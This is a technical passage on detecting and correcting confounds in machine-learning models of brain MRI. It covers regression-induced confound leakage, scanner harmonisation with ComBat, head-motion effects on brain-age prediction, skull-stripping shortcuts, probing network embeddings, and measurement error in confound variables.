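| Kept still | Region A high, region B high | Region A low, region B low |
| Moved | Region A high, region B low | Region A low, region B high |

Each region has the same average in both groups, so regression subtracts nothing. A model that uses both regions together can still identify who moved from whether the two regions' values match.

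A linear model can't use either pattern, but a random forest or neural network can. Snoek and colleagues suggest removing the confound with a non-linear regression when the brain model is non-linear. That handles curved relationships but wouldn't help in these examples, because the averages are already equal.

### Confound-leakage

Regressing out a confound can also add information about it to measurements that contained almost none. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) named this problem and showed that it can happen even when researchers correctly estimate the regression weights within cross-validation.

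Take a measurement that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a scan shows a particular fold in the cortex. In the imaginary sample, 60 people moved and 140 kept still. Suppose the fold is present in 30 of the movers and 77 of the others, so the averages are 0.50 and 0.55. Regression subtracts these averages:

| | Fold absent | Fold present |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kept still | −0.55 | 0.45 |

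Before the subtraction, the measurement was almost unrelated to movement. It now has four distinct values, and any one of them is enough to tell whether the person moved. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of cut-offs, needs only three cut-offs to recover the confound, and can then use it to predict the diagnosis. A linear model gains almost nothing because the cleaned measurement has the same average in people who moved and people who didn't.

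Something similar could happen with head size in a grey matter map. If a voxel at the edge of the brain contains exactly zero grey matter in many people, regressing out total intracranial volume (TIV) turns each zero into −(w₀ + w₁ × TIV). For those people, the "cleaned" voxel is a rescaled copy of their TIV. Leaving out voxels with many zeros avoids this.

Hamdan and colleagues first tested an extreme case in which the confound was the target itself. Subtracting it should make prediction harder, and it did make logistic regression less accurate on ten standard datasets from various fields. But it improved decision trees on eight of the datasets, and random forests and neural networks on seven. In one example with two yes-or-no measurements from heart recordings, subtraction raised a decision tree's AUC from 0.74 to 0.99 and reduced its size from 117 nodes to five.

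Rounding is enough to cause leakage. When Hamdan and colleagues predicted a random target from an unrelated measurement, subtracting the target from the measurement left R² below zero. After they rounded the measurement to one digit, the same subtraction raised R² from −0.08 to 0.70. Skewed measurements also leaked, and the leakage increased with the number of measurements. Real confounds correlate only partly with the target, but removing simulated confounds with correlations between 0.2 and 0.8 still raised accuracy on five of the ten datasets.

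Their most realistic example used recorded speech to diagnose ADHD, with 6,016 measurements from 126 people. A random forest had an AUC of 0.71. After the team regressed out age, sex, education and depression score, the AUC rose to 0.86, which researchers could present as the benefit of careful correction. Regressing out only the depression score gave 0.91. The team then shuffled each speech measurement among the participants, which destroyed any link with ADHD, and regressed out the depression score again. The AUC was still 0.84. Nearly all of the apparent accuracy could therefore come from the depression score, which correlated with diagnosis at 0.61.

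The same thing happened by accident in Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*. The team tried to predict 66 cognitive test scores from the speech of 231 healthy people. Only two scores seemed reasonably predictable, both from a test that times people as they connect circles in order. Both predictions got worse when the team stopped removing the effects of sex, age and education.

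Kuhles and colleagues then shuffled the speech measurements 1,000 times. For the first part of the test, R² was 0.26, but 20% of the shuffled datasets gave an R² at least that high, so leakage alone could explain the result. For the second part, R² was 0.21, and only 1.7% of the shuffled datasets reached that value. Speech may contain some real information about the second score, but that score was one of 66 the team had tried.

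Neither of these studies used brain scans, but leakage depends on how the data are distributed, not where they come from. Brain measurements are often skewed, rounded or full of zeros.

### Grip strength and sex, in both directions

Regression can also remove real biology. Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, using linear models trained on 970 people from the Human Connectome Project and tested on 75 others. They first predicted grip strength, with and without subtracting the effect of sex from the brain measurements and the strength scores. They then predicted sex, with and without subtracting the effect of grip strength from the brain measurements.

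| Brain measurements | R² for grip strength | After removing sex | Accuracy for sex | After removing grip strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter structure | 0.369 | −0.038 | 84.0% | 68.0% |
| White matter structure | 0.342 | 0.013 | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| Resting-state connectivity | 0.452 | 0.073 | 89.3% | 57.3% |
| Activity during left-hand movement | 0.137 | 0.015 | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Activity during right-hand movement | 0.108 | −0.037 | 78.7% | 61.3% |
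| All combined | 0.536 | 0.075 | 93.3% | 69.3% |

The results show only that sex, grip strength and the brain measurements vary together. Grip strength alone predicted sex with 94.7% accuracy, better than all the scans combined. The first two columns are usually interpreted to mean that the models predicted strength mostly by detecting sex. By the same reasoning, the last two columns would mean that the models predicted sex mostly by detecting grip strength, which hardly anyone would believe. The results don't establish which explanation is right.

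R² isn't fully comparable before and after the correction, because Weber and colleagues changed the target too. The combined model's mean absolute error fell from 5.95 to 4.78 points, because strength varies less once the difference between men and women is removed.

Regressing out a confound can remove part of a real group difference by mistake. Suppose a brain region differs between two groups and the confound has no effect on it. If the confound correlates with group membership at r, regression still removes a share of the difference equal to r². This happens because the regression doesn't include group membership, so it attributes part of the group difference to the confound. In Weber and colleagues' training data, the gap in grip strength between men and women corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72, so regressing out grip strength would remove about half of any average sex difference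 in the brain, even one not caused by strength.

This helps explain why sex classifiers do so much worse after researchers regress out TIV than after they match people on it. Ebel and colleagues describe a study in which accuracy fell from 97% to 62% after regression but was at least 92% after matching. The 62% is therefore poor evidence that little besides TIV distinguishes the sexes.

To protect the group difference, a researcher can estimate the confound's effect in healthy people only, an option in the free software library *Julearn*. The researcher can also include the target in the regression on the training data, then subtract only the confound's part. Neither method requires a test person's diagnosis. But the cleaned measurements may still correlate with the confound through the target, so Snoek and colleagues don't regard fitting the regression to one group as a way to separate the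 two sources of information. Fitting to one group doesn't prevent leakage either. When Hamdan and colleagues fitted the regression only to healthy people in the ADHD data, the AUC was 0.83 with the real speech measurements and 0.79 with shuffled ones.

### Harmonising scanners

Harmonisation is confound removal for differences between scanners or sites. The standard method, ComBat, assumes that a scanner can shift a measurement and stretch its spread:

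x = α + bz + γ + δe

x_clean = (x − α − bz − γ) / δ + α + bz

Here α is the overall average, γ is the site's shift, δ is its stretch and e is the person's own deviation. The variables in z, such as age, have effects the researcher wants to preserve. Suppose the average cortical thickness is 2.5 mm and one scanner reads 0.2 mm too high and doubles the spread. Ignoring z, a reading of 3.1 mm becomes (3.1 − 2.5 − 0.2) / 2 + 2.5 = 2.7 mm. For sites with few people, ComBat makes its estimates more stable by also using the site's other brain measurements.

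ComBat corrects differences in spread between sites, which ordinary regression leaves in the data. It still treats each measurement separately, so patterns linked to site can remain across several regions. A good check is to try to predict the site from the harmonised data. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* did this with 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites and compared the result with chance and with predictions from the original data.

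The same study found that harmonising before splitting the data makes a model look more accurate than it is, especially when each site has few people. In the studies by Snoek and More, whole-dataset regression usually made models look less accurate than they were, so researchers can't assume that processing the data before splitting it will understate accuracy. *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* uses the safer method of fitting ComBat to the training data and applying the result to the test data. This doesn't work for a site missing from the training data, because ComBat hasn't estimated a shift or stretch for it.

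A newer method also uses each voxel's position in the brain. *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu, 2026) tested it on 2,108 scans of 818 people from 58 sites in a large Alzheimer's study. Before harmonisation, average cortical thickness differed significantly between scanners at 92% of voxels, after accounting for age, diagnosis and other biological variables. Both ComBat and the new method reduced this to less than 0.5%. The best version of the new method brought the scanners' average images 7% closer together than ComBat did, but the version that processed the whole brain at once was not significantly better than ComBat.

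Reinhardt and colleagues included diagnosis among the variables to preserve, then used predictions of diagnosis to judge whether the harmonised scans had kept their biological information. This is reasonable for comparing harmonisation methods, but a poor guide to how well a model would diagnose new patients. The formula needs a person's diagnosis to preserve its effect in their scan, and a clinic doesn't have that diagnosis yet. If test scans go through the same process, their harmonised values depend on the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

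Leaving diagnosis out causes a different problem when sites have different proportions of patients. In the earlier example, one hospital scanned 80 patients and 20 volunteers, and the other scanned the reverse. Suppose their scanners are identical and the illness thins the cortex by 0.2 mm. The first hospital's average is 0.12 mm lower only because it has more patients. Subtracting each hospital's average shrinks the difference between patients and volunteers to 0.128 mm, a loss of 36%, which is the square of the 0.6 correlation between hospital and diagnosis.

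If one hospital scans only patients and the other only volunteers, the correction removes the whole difference between the groups. Including diagnosis in the model doesn't help, because the model can't separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of diagnosis when neither hospital scanned both groups. The only solution is more data, such as scans of volunteers at the first hospital.

Snoek and colleagues cite an example from Huntington's disease, in which correcting for the scanner substantially reduced accuracy only when scanner and disease were correlated. A large drop in accuracy after harmonisation may therefore mean that the model relied on scanner differences, or that harmonisation removed some of the disease signal. Comparing patients with volunteers within each site can help distinguish these explanations.

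### Reading the result

A drop in accuracy shows that the confound shares variance with whatever the model used to predict the target, but not why. The model may have relied on an artefact, the confound may be part of the biology, or the regression may have removed a real difference that happened to correlate with the confound. The team has to decide between these explanations using the causal diagram it drew beforehand.

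Unchanged accuracy after removing a confound doesn't prove that the predictions are independent of it. In Spisak's autism model, removing the effects of movement barely changed the AUC, although the original predictions were clearly associated with movement. Running the partial confounder test on the new predictions is a better way to check for independence.

A rise can be genuine, because subtracting head size from hippocampal volume can make shrinkage easier to see. But it always calls for a leakage check, especially with a non-linear model:

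1. **Shuffle the brain measurements.** Shuffle each one among the participants, then repeat the regression, training and testing. Accuracy above chance means that the regression is adding confound information.
2. **Predict the confound from the cleaned measurements.** Use new people and the same type of algorithm as the brain model. If the cleaned measurements predict the confound better than the original ones did, the regression added information. If they predict it less well but still above chance, some information survived.
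3. **Shuffle the confounds.** Repeat the regression with each person's confound values replaced by someone else's. If accuracy rises just as much, the real confound isn't responsible. If the rise disappears, the confound matters, but this doesn't distinguish leakage from a genuine improvement.

The first check, shuffling the measurements, can miss leakage that depends on how a measurement and a confound vary together. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, regressing out the confound raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42, although the measurement had no real link with the target beyond the confound. With shuffled measurements, R² stayed around zero. Shuffling only among people with the same confound value reproduced the rise, but this is impractical with several confounds or a continuous one.

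In *Confound-leakage*, a preprint of the same work, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) proposed another check, predicting the target from the part of the measurements that the regression subtracts. That part is only a weighted sum of the confounds, so the check nearly repeats the confound-only baseline. A high score shows that the confounds contain information about the target that could leak, but not that it has leaked.

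Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule out leakage completely. If accuracy rises and the checks disagree, the researcher can repeat the analysis with a linear model, which showed no leakage in their tests. If the improvement appears only with the non-linear model, the uncorrected accuracy is safer to report.

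## Altering the scan and inspecting what the model has encoded

The checks so far compare different people, and those who lie still in a scanner differ from those who fidget in more than scan quality. They may be healthier, for example, which could also make their brains look younger. Hanson, Adkins and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the reliability of brain age algorithms*, argue that comparing different people can't separate these explanations, and that it is better to scan each person both still and moving. The anatomy is the same in both scans, so a consistent change in the predictions must come from the movement.

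A researcher can do something similar with software by adding noise or blur to a good scan and running the model again. Either way, the researcher has to be able to run the model on new images.

### Scanning the same people still and moving

MR-ART is a public dataset of 148 healthy adults, each scanned three times on one machine. They kept still for the first scan. In the other two they nodded whenever the word "MOVE" appeared on a screen, which happened five times in one scan and ten times in the other.

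In *The effect of head motion on brain age prediction*, Vakli, Weiss and colleagues (2023) used MR-ART to test two neural networks that predict age from the whole three-dimensional image. They trained the networks on 26,897 UK Biobank scans, then adapted them to the MR-ART scanner using 361 scans of people who weren't in MR-ART. Two neuroradiologists, who didn't know which scans involved nodding, rated each MR-ART scan as good, medium or bad, with bad meaning unusable for clinical diagnosis.

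Thirty-five people had a good scan when still, a medium one with five nods and a bad one with ten. The table shows their average predicted age minus their average true age:

| Network | Good, still | Medium, five nods | Bad, ten nods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D CNN | −1.1 years | +1.6 years | +7.1 years |
| SFCN-reg | −1.3 years | +0.9 years | +5.8 years |

Predicted ages were 7 to 8 years higher on people's bad scans than on their good ones. On medium scans they were 2.7 and 2.3 years higher, and about 3 years higher in a larger group of 54 people who had both a good and a medium scan. Radiologists would accept the medium scans, so a quality check that removes only unusable images leaves this bias in the data. *The effect of head motion on brain age prediction* (2024), the version published in *NeuroImage*, reaches the same conclusions.

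Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. The 3D CNN's mean absolute error fell slightly, from 3.78 years on the good scans to 3.58 on the medium ones, even though its predictions rose by 2.7 years. The model underestimated age on the good scans and overestimated it on the medium ones.

These shifts are large compared with the effects brain-age studies look for. Most of the schizophrenia studies listed in *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions* (Moqadam, Dadar and Zeighami, 2024) report that patients' brains look roughly 2.5 to 5.5 years older than expected. But movement adds to a group difference only to the extent that one group has more affected scans. If 40% of patients and 10% of volunteers had medium-quality scans and everyone else had good ones, a shift of 2.7 years would produce a false difference of about 0.8 years.

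Moqadam and colleagues also tested models that predict age from brain measurements, using 121 of the MR-ART participants. Ten nods added 2.35 years to predictions from grey matter density and 3.46 years to predictions from cortical thickness. Five nods added 0.95 and 2.28 years, respectively.

The models had learned from sharp images and may have handled blurred ones poorly, but that can explain only part of the effect. Moqadam and colleagues tested this by training new models within MR-ART, first on the still scans and then on the ten-nod scans. With training on still scans, ten nods added 0.99 years for grey matter density and 1.49 for cortical thickness. With training on ten-nod scans, the moving scans again looked older than the still ones, by 0.79 and 0.89 years respectively.

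### Why some models shift less than others

Hanson and colleagues ran five publicly available brain-age algorithms on 138 of the same people. The last two columns compare the scan in which each person nodded ten times with the one in which they kept still.

| Algorithm | Mean absolute error, still | Mean absolute error, ten nods | Typical shift | Shifted by no more than 3.55 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
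| brainageR | 4.0 years | 7.2 years | +5.4 years | 34% of people |
| XGBoost | 6.9 years | 9.0 years | +3.6 years | 45% |
| ENIGMA | 10.0 years | 11.5 years | +1.6 years | 52% |
| DeepBrainNet | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | +0.8 years | 78% |
| pyment | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | −0.6 years | 86% |

Pyment's predictions barely changed, while those of SFCN-reg, which has the same basic design, shifted by 7 years between good and bad scans. The design therefore can't explain pyment's stability, but the training data may. Pyment was trained on more than 30,000 scans from many studies, and Hanson and colleagues believe these included scans of many people who moved. Vakli and colleagues trained SFCN-reg on UK Biobank scans after leaving out the unusable ones. The comparison isn't exact because their 7-year figure comes only from people whose ten-nod scan was bad.

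Even pyment's prediction shifted by more than 3.55 years in about one person in seven. Some of that shift may be ordinary variation between two scans of the same person. It's impossible to tell how much from MR-ART, because it has only one still scan of each participant. Similar datasets should include a second still scan.

The results may also not carry over to patients. The participants were healthy, averaged about 30 years old, and moved on instruction. Earlier research suggests that nodding is the most common movement in scanners, but patients may also drift slowly or twitch.

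### Adding artefacts in steps

Few teams have still and moving scans of the population they study. They can degrade good scans instead:

1. Choose good scans from patients and volunteers.
2. Apply one artefact at several strengths, including zero, before any other processing.
3. Run the usual processing and then the model.
4. For each person, subtract the prediction at zero strength from the prediction at each other strength.
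5. Plot the average shift and its spread against the measured quality of the altered scans, with separate lines for patients and volunteers.

The artefact must be added before the other processing because that processing may remove it, as N4 is meant to remove a bias field. The zero-strength scan should go through the same resampling as the others, since resampling slightly blurs an image. If the model predicts a diagnosis, log odds are a better measure of the change in its prediction than probability, which can hardly change if it is already close to 0 or 1.

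Adding a random value to each voxel simulates noise, and averaging each voxel with its neighbours simulates blur. For a bias field, the researcher multiplies the image by a smooth random pattern. *Improving MR image quality with a multi-task model, using convolutional losses* generates the pattern from this covariance:

cov(r) = exp(−(π/4) × (r/l)²)

Here r is the distance between two points and l sets how smooth the pattern is. Points a distance l apart have a correlation of 0.46, and points 2l apart have almost none.

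To change head size, the researcher enlarges or shrinks the image. *Comprehensive analysis of synthetic learning applied to neonatal brain MRI segmentation* does this with factors from 0.9 to 1.1 when creating training images. Volume changes with the cube of length, so if all three dimensions change by the same factor, a TIV of 1,500 ml becomes anything from 1,094 to 1,997 ml. Increasing TIV by 10% takes a factor of only 1.032.

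Scaling the scan won't change the predictions if the processing pipeline fits every brain to a standard template, as many do, because that undoes the scaling. Scaling also thickens the cortex, by 3.2% in this example, whereas people with naturally larger heads have barely thicker cortices. An age model might therefore predict a younger age because of the thicker cortex rather than the larger head.

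*Simulated MRI Artifacts* tested a network that outlines brain tumours on scans with seven artefacts at a range of strengths. Movement and uneven brightness were among the four that reduced its performance most. The other artefacts included processing mistakes, such as mislabelled or misaligned images and failed skull removal, which are also worth testing in a prediction model.

A steep line on the plot shows that the model is sensitive to an artefact, but not that the artefact produced the model's original accuracy. For example, movement changed the predicted age by years in the networks that Vakli and colleagues trained on UK Biobank. But Chyzhyk and colleagues found that movement barely predicts age in UK Biobank, so it is unlikely to be why the networks predict age well there.

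To estimate how much an artefact contributes to a difference between groups, the researcher multiplies the slope by the groups' difference in quality. If half a grade of extra noise raises predicted age by one year, the 0.003-grade difference that Raoul and colleagues found in schizophrenia would add only 0.006 years.

### How realistic simulated movement is

Movement is the hardest artefact to simulate. Over several minutes, a scanner records spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, and a computer combines them into an image. If the head turns halfway through, some of the frequencies are recorded with it in a different position.

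Software imitates this by rotating copies of a finished image, converting each copy to spatial frequencies, combining the parts that match each moment of the scan, and converting the result back to an image. Olsson, Millward and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data*, did this to the still scans in MR-ART and compared the results with real moving scans of the same people. The standard function in TorchIO, a free software library, turns the head in random directions at random times. They tested this function and their own modified version, which imitated evenly spaced nods.

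They measured realism by how much movement disrupted the software's outline of the cortex, using the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the outlines from the still and moving scans overlap perfectly. On average, the standard simulation lowered the overlap by 0.15 more than real movement did. The modified version came within 0.03 of the effect of real movement.

In the standard simulation, image quality also didn't worsen steadily as the number of movements rose from five to ten. A plot of predictions against the number of simulated movements could therefore look flat or erratic even for a sensitive model, so the horizontal axis should show measured quality. Real scans varied more than either kind of simulation, because people given the same instruction moved by different amounts.

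Simulated movement can still be useful. Bricout and colleagues trained a network to estimate movement using only simulated artefacts, and its estimates correlated well with human ratings of the real movement in MR-ART. A team could sensibly simulate the artefact across its own scans, then use MR-ART to check the size of the effect.

### Giving the model only part of the scan

Instead of adding an artefact, a researcher can remove everything except the suspected shortcut and train a new model on what is left. One suspected shortcut is the sharp outline left by skull-stripping, a step in many pipelines that deletes the skull and everything else outside the brain. *An unexpected confounder* (Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) showed that networks use the shape of this outline to classify scans from different databases, even when it shouldn't be clinically relevant. Standard processing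 only shifts, rotates, stretches and skews each brain to fit a template, but warping the images so that the outlines matched removed the effect.

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, tested how accurately a network can classify scans without the brain's internal shading. They used 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people matched on age and sex. They trained the same network on ordinary scans and on black-and-white versions, in which every voxel brighter than a threshold became white and the rest black. Chance accuracy was 50%.

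| Version of the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brightness | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

After skull-stripping, the network did as well on the high-threshold images as on the ordinary ones, so it didn't need the contrast between grey and white matter. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks learned a shortcut from the brain contours that skull-stripping introduced. Their heatmaps of the voxels that contributed most to each decision also highlighted the contours.

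The evidence that this is an artefact is weaker than the evidence that shading is unnecessary. Tinauer and colleagues chose the thresholds to preserve signs of shrinkage, such as enlarged fluid spaces. Shrinkage is a real effect of Alzheimer's disease. Removing the skull may also have helped because a small network learns more easily without irrelevant tissue. Training on a solid silhouette of the brain, with the fluid spaces filled in, would be a stricter test of the outline's role.

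Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, divided scans differently. They used pretrained networks to turn each scan into an anatomy image, which keeps the shapes but evens out differences between scanners, and 512 numbers describing the scan's contrast. They then predicted sex, race and age from each. These results come from training on three datasets together. Balanced accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, so 0.5 is chance.

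| Input | Sex, balanced accuracy | Race, balanced accuracy | Age, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 0.96 | 0.91 | 3.91 years |
| Anatomy only | 0.96 | 0.93 | 4.35 years |
| Contrast only | 0.78 | 0.68 | 5.21 years |

Anatomy alone predicted sex and race about as well as the full scan. Age differences between the datasets could explain most of why contrast alone looks informative about age. One dataset had an average age of 29, and the other two had averages of 72 and 75. A model that recognised the dataset and guessed its average age would have an error of about 5.4 years, assuming roughly normal age distributions. The contrast model's error was hardly lower.

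The contrast models usually failed on a new dataset. When Avci and colleagues trained on one dataset of older adults and tested on the young adults, balanced accuracy for sex was 0.50 from contrast, 0.82 from anatomy and 0.65 from the full scan. The full scan contains all the anatomy, so its lower score suggests that the full-scan model relied partly on contrast that didn't generalize to the young adults.

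The separation was imperfect. The contrast numbers still predicted intracranial volume with an R² of 0.81, so the contrast model may have predicted sex partly from head size. Avci and colleagues attribute most of this to links between scanner settings and the people scanned, because the settings alone predicted intracranial volume with an R² of 0.74. The 0.74 figure deserves checking because it is surprisingly high, given how much head size varies among people scanned with the same settings. The anatomy images also predicted the scanner and protocol with 42.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 6.7% by chance.

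A partial-input test, like a confound-only baseline, shows what a model could learn from the suspect information, not what an existing model learned from the full scan.

### Reading confounds from internal features

A neural network converts a scan into successive lists of numbers, and its last layer usually calculates the prediction as a weighted sum of the final list, h. A linear probe is a regression that predicts a confound from the same list:

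ĉ = w · h + b

The researcher fits the probe on some people and measures its R² on others. A high R² means that the network has encoded the confound, but the last layer might give that information no weight. Rane, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *DeepRepViz*, therefore combine the R² with a measure of whether the probe and the last layer use the list in the same way:

Con-score = R² × |cos θ|

θ is the angle between the probe's weights and the last layer's weights. If the probe has an R² of 0.5 and the cosine is 0.6, the Con-score is 0.3. The score is 0 if the two sets of weights are at right angles, and 1 if the probe is perfect and the weights point in the same or exactly opposite directions.

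Rane and colleagues trained three networks on structural scans from 12,000 UK Biobank participants and calculated the score for eight variables. In the network that predicted heavy drinking, sex had the highest score, at 0.35, and most of the people it labelled as heavy drinkers were men. In the network that predicted speed on a cognitive test, age scored 0.3. Both networks predicted poorly, with an R² or equivalent below 0.07. In the network that predicted sex, total brain volume scored 0.18 and none of the other seven variables appeared to be encoded.

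A reviewer of the conference version objected that the simulations were too simple and that the score might misclassify a mediator as a confounder. Rane, Kim and colleagues (2024) agreed that the score can't distinguish the two, and described a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be a confounder.

A Con-score above zero isn't sufficient to show that a model uses movement. The movement-blind model from the imaginary sample never uses it, but if the model's final list contains a single number, the cosine is 1 and the Con-score equals the R² between its predictions and movement, which is 0.19.

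Predictions can also correlate with the confound when the Con-score is low. Suppose two numbers in the list correlate at 0.95, the last layer uses only the first and the probe uses only the second. Their weights are at right angles, so the Con-score is 0, yet the predictions correlate at 0.95 with the probe's estimate of the confound. Researchers should therefore also run the partial confounder test on the final predictions.

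### Scanner effects in foundation models

Probes are especially useful for foundation models, which are large networks that researchers train once on many scans and then reuse for other tasks. Such a model produces a list of numbers for each person, called an embedding. A diagnostic tool built from embeddings also receives any scanner information they contain.

Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, examined two foundation models for functional MRI, BrainLM and SwiFT. They trained simple classifiers to predict site and diagnosis from the models' embeddings of 760 children and adolescents in ADHD-200, who came from nine sites or batches. The table gives the results for linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier. ComBat is the harmonisation method described earlier.

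| Embedding | Site | Diagnosis | Site after ComBat | Diagnosis after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM | 94.3% | 66.7% | 28.5% | 65.8% |
| SwiFT | 89.5% | 71.1% | 25.4% | 61.0% |

The embeddings identified the site far better than they identified the diagnosis. Because 64% of the participants didn't have ADHD and two of the sites had no patients, guessing the more common diagnosis at each site would be right 67% of the time. BrainLM's diagnosis predictions were no better than that, and SwiFT's were only slightly better.

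Tao and colleagues then combined only the volunteers from one site with only the patients from another. A classifier using SwiFT embeddings separated the two groups with 100% accuracy, and did so again when they swapped which site supplied the patients. With patients and volunteers from both sites, accuracy was 60.8%, below the 73% possible by labelling everyone healthy, so the perfect scores came from recognising the site.

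After ComBat, the linear classifier identified the site no better than always guessing the largest one, which would be right 28% of the time. But a non-linear classifier still identified it with 64.0% accuracy from BrainLM and 52.2% from SwiFT. A team that checked harmonised embeddings only with a linear classifier would wrongly conclude that the site information had been removed.

Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis predictions as essentially unaffected by ComBat, but SwiFT's accuracy with the linear classifier fell by 10 points after ComBat. ComBat could have removed either site information or real signs of ADHD. Scanning the same people at several sites would help show which, since any consistent difference between sites in their embeddings would come from the site, not ADHD.

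## Errors that survive a clean result

A model can pass all the checks described so far and still rely on a confound if the team didn't measure that confound, measured it inaccurately, or tested for it in an unsuitable sample.

### Measurement error in the confound

Reliability is the share of a measurement's variation that reflects the true quantity, with random error making up the rest. Researchers can estimate it by measuring everyone twice and correlating the two sets of values.

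Suppose a model's output is exactly how much each person moved during the structural scan, and true movement correlates at 0.5 with the target. The team only has average framewise displacement from the functional scan, which measures structural movement with a reliability of 0.6. Random error multiplies every correlation by √0.6, so measured movement correlates at 0.775 with the predictions and 0.387 with the target. The product of these is 0.3, and their squares are 0.6 and 0.15. The partial correlation of prediction and target, given measured movement, is:

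(0.5 − 0.3) / √((1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.6)) = 0.2 / √(0.85 × 0.4) = 0.34

The model contains nothing but movement, yet it appears to predict something beyond movement. With more than about 35 people, a correlation of that size is statistically significant. The method of Dinga and colleagues goes wrong in the same way, as the third column shows:

| Reliability of the measured confound | Variance the confound explains | Variance wrongly credited to the model | Partial correlation |
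|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 17.5% | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 10% | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 24.75% | 0.25% | 0.06 |

Even at a reliability of 0.9, which is high for a measure of movement, the false signal would be significant in a sample of about 120.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In their simulated data, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left it at 0.33. The correlation adjusted for these ratings was falsely significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

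This problem is worse in large studies, such as those the size of UK Biobank, because a larger sample makes a small leftover correlation significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a variable with no effect of its own would wrongly appear to be a separate predictor, which should happen 5% of the time. With 300 people and true correlations of 0.4, the rate was 19% at a reliability of 0.4 and 9% at 0.8. With 30,000 people and true correlations of only 0.2, the rates at those same reliabilities were 76% and 25%.

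They also reported that false positives peak at moderate reliability, which would mean that a very poor measure of movement produces fewer false positives than a mediocre one. In *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) traced this peak to an assumption that the predictor and the confound are equally unreliable. If only the confound contains error, measuring it better always shrinks the false correlation. This case applies here because the researcher has the model's exact output.

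The partial confounder test does catch the movement model. Among people with the same target value, the model's predictions still correlate at 0.73 with measured movement. So the warning sign is a model that passes the full test but clearly fails the partial test. Random error in the confound only makes the partial test less powerful, but error in the target causes false alarms. If a model perfectly predicts people's true memory, and the memory test has a reliability of 0.6, the predictions will appear to follow any confound that correlates at 0.5 with true memory, again with a partial correlation of 0.34.

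The cheapest further check needs three correlations, where m is the measured confound:

break-even reliability = r(ŷ, m) × r(m, y) / r(ŷ, y)

In the example, the break-even reliability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the true reliability could be that low, the confound could explain everything. For age group in Spisak's model of fluid intelligence, the break-even value is only about 0.06. Even broad age bands are far more reliable than that, so age can't be the whole explanation. The formula assumes linear relationships and purely random error, so it doesn't hold if the confound and the brain measurements share errors, as they may when one program calculates both.

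Combining several metrics helps if their errors are independent. Averaging three measures that each have a reliability of 0.6 raises the reliability to 0.82 and lowers the false partial correlation from 0.34 to 0.24. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true confound as a hidden variable behind several measurements and estimate the error from how well the measurements agree. A researcher with only one measurement has to assume its reliability, and should repeat the analysis over a range of reliabilities to see where the conclusion changes.

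Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues considered this approach for UK Biobank but noted that the dataset generally has only one measurement of each confound. But UK Biobank had scanned 1,587 people a second time, about two years later on average. Those scans could give a rough lower limit on reliability, since real change over two years also weakens the correlation between the two measurements.

A small repeat-scan study is a better source. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Study Design and Analysis of MR Imaging Markers*, pair one with the main dataset and use it for regression calibration, which replaces each error-prone value with an estimate of the true one. The calibration has to use the model's predictions as well as the measured confound to correct a partial correlation, because shrinking every movement score towards the average only rescales the scores and leaves the partial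 correlation at 0.34. Zoh and colleagues suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to spend money on measuring a nuisance variable than on measuring the variable of interest.

### Confounds nobody measured

A quality rating summarises the whole scan, so an artefact confined to one region barely affects it. If more patients than volunteers have dental work that distorts the image near the front of the brain, a model could use the distortion to tell the groups apart even though every scan is rated good. Retraining the model without the affected region is a quick way to check for this.

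Image metrics don't measure medication either. *Identifying a whole‐brain connectome‐based model in drug‐naïve Parkinson's disease* reports a model that predicts the severity of movement symptoms from functional connectivity. With head movement included as a nuisance variable, the model's predictions correlated with true severity at 0.835 in patients who had never taken medication, but at only 0.219 in a separate group taking it. Medication could explain the drop, but so could overfitting to the first group. Checking whether predictions vary with dose among the treated patients would take very little work.

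Scanners also change in ways that researchers discover late. UK Biobank uses identical scanners at every site, yet Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues list four replacements of the head coil and a slow, heat-related drift that affected the diffusion scans. An accidental change of settings affected one type of scan in 3,355 people. FreeSurfer processed the scans of 1,301 people differently because they lacked a second type of structural scan. If people who struggle to lie still are more likely to miss that scan, the difference in processing becomes a confound.

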